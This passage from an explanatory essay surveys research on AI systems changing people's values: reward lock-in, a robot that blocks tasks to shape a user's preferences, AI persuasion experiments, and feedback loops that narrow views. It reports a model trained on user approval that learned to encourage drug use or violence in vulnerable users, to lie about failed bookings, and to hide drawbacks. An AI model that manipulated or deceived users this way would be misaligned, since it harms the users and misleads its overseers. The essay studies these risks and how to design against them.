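Serving the man's initial values protects him if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the best policy by those values is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he begins to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, meaning that a system holds one person to a particular reward function, whereas *value lock-in* usually refers to whole societies. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns for as long as he uses it. Retraining the chatbot later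 may not help, because by then the user may sincerely ask it to keep encouraging them.

A system can also change people's values without arguing, by changing what they do. In another of their examples, a person and a robot cook together in a video game, and the person comes to enjoy whichever task they do more often. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes delivering onions can be satisfied more often. A robot that maximises satisfaction at each moment therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like delivering onions. If the robot instead maximises the person's initial preference for plates, it has a reason to stop them from ever picking up an onion, even when that would improve the team's score. The dinner assistant could influence Bob in the same way, since he may grow to like Thai food just by eating it often.

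### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues find that a system's planning horizon affects its influence in several ways. The idea from the conspiracy example, that a system would be safer if it planned only a step or two ahead, is therefore only partly true.

A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty conversations, a system that plans only five conversations ahead can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also leaves more time for the gains from a change to make up for the satisfaction lost in bringing it about. Suppose a user's satisfaction averages 0.5 per step now and would average 0.6 after a change of taste, but bringing about the change reduces total satisfaction by 20. The gains would make up for that loss 200 steps after the change.

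Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions, where the change is predictable and irreversible. Let $\bar r_{\text{before}}$ be the best long-run average satisfaction available without the change, and $\bar r_{\text{after}}$ an average that some policy achieves after it, with each step judged by the person's values at the time. If

$$\bar r_{\text{after}}>\bar r_{\text{before}}$$

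then over any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy changes the person. The size of the difference affects only how long the horizon has to be.

But a system with a short horizon can fail to account for the harm its influence does later. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead serves it. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues mention as one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people.

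### Eight objectives

They then compare eight objectives that a designer might give a system when people's values can change. Several refer to *inaction*, a policy under which the system does nothing and the person's values develop without its influence.

| Objective | What it optimises | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the person's values at that step | Rewards changing people into selves who are easier to please |
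| Final reward | All steps, judged by the values at the end | Ignores every objection from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | All steps, judged by the values at the start | Can lock those values in, or make later selves miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step, judged by the values the person would probably have had at that step under inaction | Can still favour harmful influence, and gives up on helping values improve |
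| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of the person's values unchanged | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, judged by current values | Can still favour quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | All steps, judged by one set of values that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose those values, and pursuing them can still change the person |
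| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible self likes at least as much as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one self without being worse for another | Often permits nothing but inaction |

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for *unambiguously desirable*. ParetoUD allows a system to change someone only if all the selves that person could become agree that the result is no worse than doing nothing. A tutor could meet this condition if the pupil would welcome the lessons both before and after taking them.

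The next table compares the objectives on particular cases, including the man and the conspiracy theories, the would-be poet who would hate being a poet, and the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. It leaves out privileged reward, which can give either answer depending on the values the designer chooses. The man starts as a sceptic, and the system plans at least three steps ahead unless it is myopic.

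| Objective | Shows conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her to exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes, until the last step | Yes |
| Initial reward | No | Yes | No |
| Natural-shifts reward | No | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | Yes | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Under final reward, the system stops pushing the poet at the last step so that his old ambition returns in time for him to judge the result by it.

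No row has "no" for the conspiracy theories, "no" for the poetry and "yes" for the exercise. The two objectives that avoid the clear mistakes do so by leaving everyone alone. Carroll and colleagues consider that roughly acceptable for the tired woman, and find it hard to say whether nudging her would be right. But a system that can never encourage anyone would be of little use for teaching or therapy, where changing people is often the purpose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes ParetoUD, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

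The original analysis of ParetoUD covers only one person, and the rule has a further problem when a system serves several. Suppose each self of each friend can veto anything worse than inaction. If Ann and Bob would take turns without the assistant, Bob's original self can rightly veto four Thai dinners. But if Ann would choose every time without the assistant, four Thai dinners are no worse for Bob than inaction, and Ann can veto giving him even one Indian dinner. The rule would then prevent the assistant from correcting the unfair arrangement it was supposed to correct.

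The choice among these objectives is implicit in current training methods. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks comes closest to optimizing real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings can resemble optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. These matches are approximate, but both objectives are among the most permissive in the table.

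### Persuasion and how long it lasts

A system's incentive to influence people matters only if it can influence them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The table shows how many points further each kind of persuader moved people, compared with the control group.

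| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 14 |

The debaters had researched the topics for about eight hours before their first attempt and could earn bonuses for doing well. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

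The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

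In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI model increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments to rate the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

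So a single conversation with an AI model can greatly change what someone says that day, but only slightly change what they think months later. Even the lasting change may not be a change in values. Someone who supports a policy after hearing new claims about it may be applying the same values as before, and if the claims were false, they now hold a mistaken belief. The participants had also volunteered for paid research, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing with a political campaign's chatbot.

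Short-lived persuasion can still distort a pluralism score. Bob's new taste has to last only four evenings for the assistant to score 16. If people are assessed right after talking to the assistant, it can persuade them again before each assessment. Measuring satisfaction after a period without contact would remove some of this gain. It wouldn't cover regular use, though, because participants in the follow-up talked with a persuader only briefly, while many people use an assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI systems.

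### Training on users' approval

In those experiments, the researchers told the models to persuade, but a system can also learn to manipulate users from training that rewards it for pleasing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. These users asked for political opinions, advice on a risky choice, or help with a personal problem or a booking.

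At first, the model almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rated encouragement highly. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. It also left out the drawbacks of harmful choices that users were considering, which made them more likely to go ahead.

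All the simulated users in these tests were exploitable, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the personal-problems test in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

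Precautions helped only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking test, this filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but it led the model to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

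Limiting training to conversations of one or two messages didn't prevent manipulation. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten messages, but training became too unstable to show whether longer planning made manipulation worse. The experiment shows how a system trained on approval could treat a vulnerable minority differently from everyone else. But it measured the ratings and choices of simulated users, so it can't show that such a model would change anyone's values.

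Evidence from real use is less direct. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which employs some of the researchers. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For value judgements, this meant conversations in which the user left a moral question to Claude. In some of these, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user cared about.

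Severe cases were rare. Even the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training on approval would encourage more of them. Such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people who send feedback may have changed.

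The study mostly measures the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what someone valued before the conversation or did afterwards. Some transcripts did show this. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The study doesn't establish how often users' values changed.

### When a model learns from people it has influenced

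Small effects on individuals could add up if a model learns from its users, influences them, and then learns from them again. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could leave a population with one dominant set of beliefs or values that is hard to dislodge. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real chatbot users.

In the mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the system what they currently believe. The system combines these reports and announces the result, which everybody uses to update their beliefs. The people treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their inflated confidence back to the system.

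How much this matters depends on trust. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the system gives to each person's report and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the system's announcement. Every round trip multiplies the old evidence by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

The outcome depends on whether the number of people multiplied by both weights is above or below 1. For 100 people, the product is 1 when both weights are 0.1. If both weights are 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echo fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If both are 0.2, the product is 4, so the echo grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

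That threshold, which looks alarmingly low, comes from a model that assumes nobody ever notices the double counting and people don't talk to one another. The paper acknowledges that trust may also fall as the group grows. The theorem is also about a quantity with a true value, and Ann's liking for Thai food has no such value for a group to get wrong. For tastes and many moral questions, the model therefore shows only how people could become more confident and more alike without any new reason.

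In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play both 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum and an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the simulated people began in two camps and held almost identical views after 200 rounds. But the researchers instructed them to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it, so the convergence may reflect the instructions and the language model more than how real people behave.

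The data from real users came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in the users' messages. They then checked whether the trend in variety turned downwards when the service switched to a newer version of a model, since newer versions had learned from more recent human data.

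The researchers' main measure showed a loss of variety at all three version switches they could test. The overall trends were less consistent, with variety falling over time among GPT-4 users but rising among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not.

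Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. A new version may attract different uses. The variety of concepts in people's messages is also an indirect measure of their values, since someone can stop asking a chatbot about religion without becoming less religious. Nobody has yet shown that this loop narrows the values of a real population.

If a system changes people's values, the change will be hard to detect with the methods used to keep its model of those values up to date. Freedman's jury stays current by recruiting new people at regular intervals. But if the system has already influenced the population, the recruits will share the values it spread, and the measured gap between jury and population could be zero. A system can therefore contribute to value lock-in by following people's values closely as well as by ignoring them.

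### Comparing with a world without the system

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's values would have developed if the system had done nothing, whether or not the system gained from it. Designers can use that inaction case as a baseline. Suppose people like Bob have a 30% chance of coming to prefer Thai food within a year without an assistant. The natural-shifts objective would then evaluate his dinners at the end of the year by giving 30% weight to the preferences of a Bob who likes Thai food and 70% to those of a Bob who likes Indian. These weights stay the same whatever the assistant does to his taste, so it gains nothing by persuading him.

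A developer could estimate the 30% by withholding the assistant from a random group and comparing their preferences with those of people who have it. Qiu and colleagues propose similar trials, including a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. If half the people with the assistant come to prefer Thai food and 30% of the others do, the assistant accounts for 20 percentage points. However, the trial can't identify which individuals the assistant changed, so the assistant would have to apply the same mixed standard to users it had persuaded and users who came to love Thai food independently.

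The comparison also gets harder as AI systems spread, because people without the assistant still talk to people who have it and read text that other AI systems wrote. And a baseline isn't necessarily good. Without the assistant, the man might have found the conspiracy theories by himself, and an assistant tied to the baseline would have to judge its work partly by the values he would likely have held as a believer.

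### Limits and consent

A designer could instead limit what the system may do. In the persuasion experiments, a cap on length and speed reduced the models' effect by about 4 points, but they still matched elite debaters with hours of coaching, so such a cap is only a partial safeguard. Filtering out manipulative training examples can lead the system to manipulate in ways the filter doesn't recognise, as the booking test showed. A complete ban on influence isn't workable where every action affects people. For example, if Bob comes to like whatever he eats often, every booking influences him.

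Since some influence is welcome, a better rule might permit influence that people have agreed to. The tired woman could ask her trainer to push her when she doesn't feel like exercising. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that deferring to someone else isn't harmful in itself, but is more likely to become harmful without informed consent or safeguards. The objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare can't express such agreements directly, because the reward functions rate what the system does but not the change from one set of values to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding ratings of these changes, so that a person could approve of becoming fitter and reject becoming a conspiracy theorist.

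A user can consent to a change in their values either before or after it happens, and neither judgment is fully reliable. An assistant could ask before the change and again after a break long enough for short-term persuasion to fade. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that a break of several months would remove most of the effect of one conversation, though perhaps not of daily ones. Thumbs-up ratings can't replace these questions, because users rated the more worrying conversations above average.

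In a group, one person's consent may not be enough. Bob may be happy for the assistant to introduce him to Thai food, but Eve then loses her only ally and, under the best split, half her Indian dinners. People are normally free to change their tastes without asking their friends. But if the assistant that divides the dinners also chooses whom to introduce to which food, it could create the majority it then books for. The friends could reasonably ask it to ignore, when dividing the dinners, any change of taste that it set out to cause.

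### Keeping disagreement visible

A system may also narrow people's views without persuading them, by never telling them that others disagree. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how this can happen when a chatbot agrees with whoever is using it. The chatbot looks pluralistic because it expresses all its users' opinions, but each user hears only their own. They recommend that a chatbot acknowledge the limits of any view it gives, point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only in response to reasons. They call changing position in response to reasons *repair*, and propose a score that separates it from giving in to pressure.

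They tried the score on two models, using 198 test cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o. Both models tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions, and rarely gave good reasons for changing position. The test is small and concerns how models respond to people, so it doesn't show that a chatbot would help users keep or improve their values by pointing out disagreement. Too much disagreement could also pressure users, particularly when it comes from a system that can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes.

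The dinner assistant could make disagreement visible by keeping a dated record of what each friend wanted and showing it to the group with the score. The friends would then see that the score had risen from 4 to 16 and that Bob had stopped asking for Indian food, and they could ask him why. The designers could also lower the score whenever tastes converge, but that would penalise the assistant even if Bob had come to share Ann's taste by himself. It would also give the assistant an incentive to keep their tastes apart. Showing the record instead lets the friends judge whether they came to agree without the assistant's influence.
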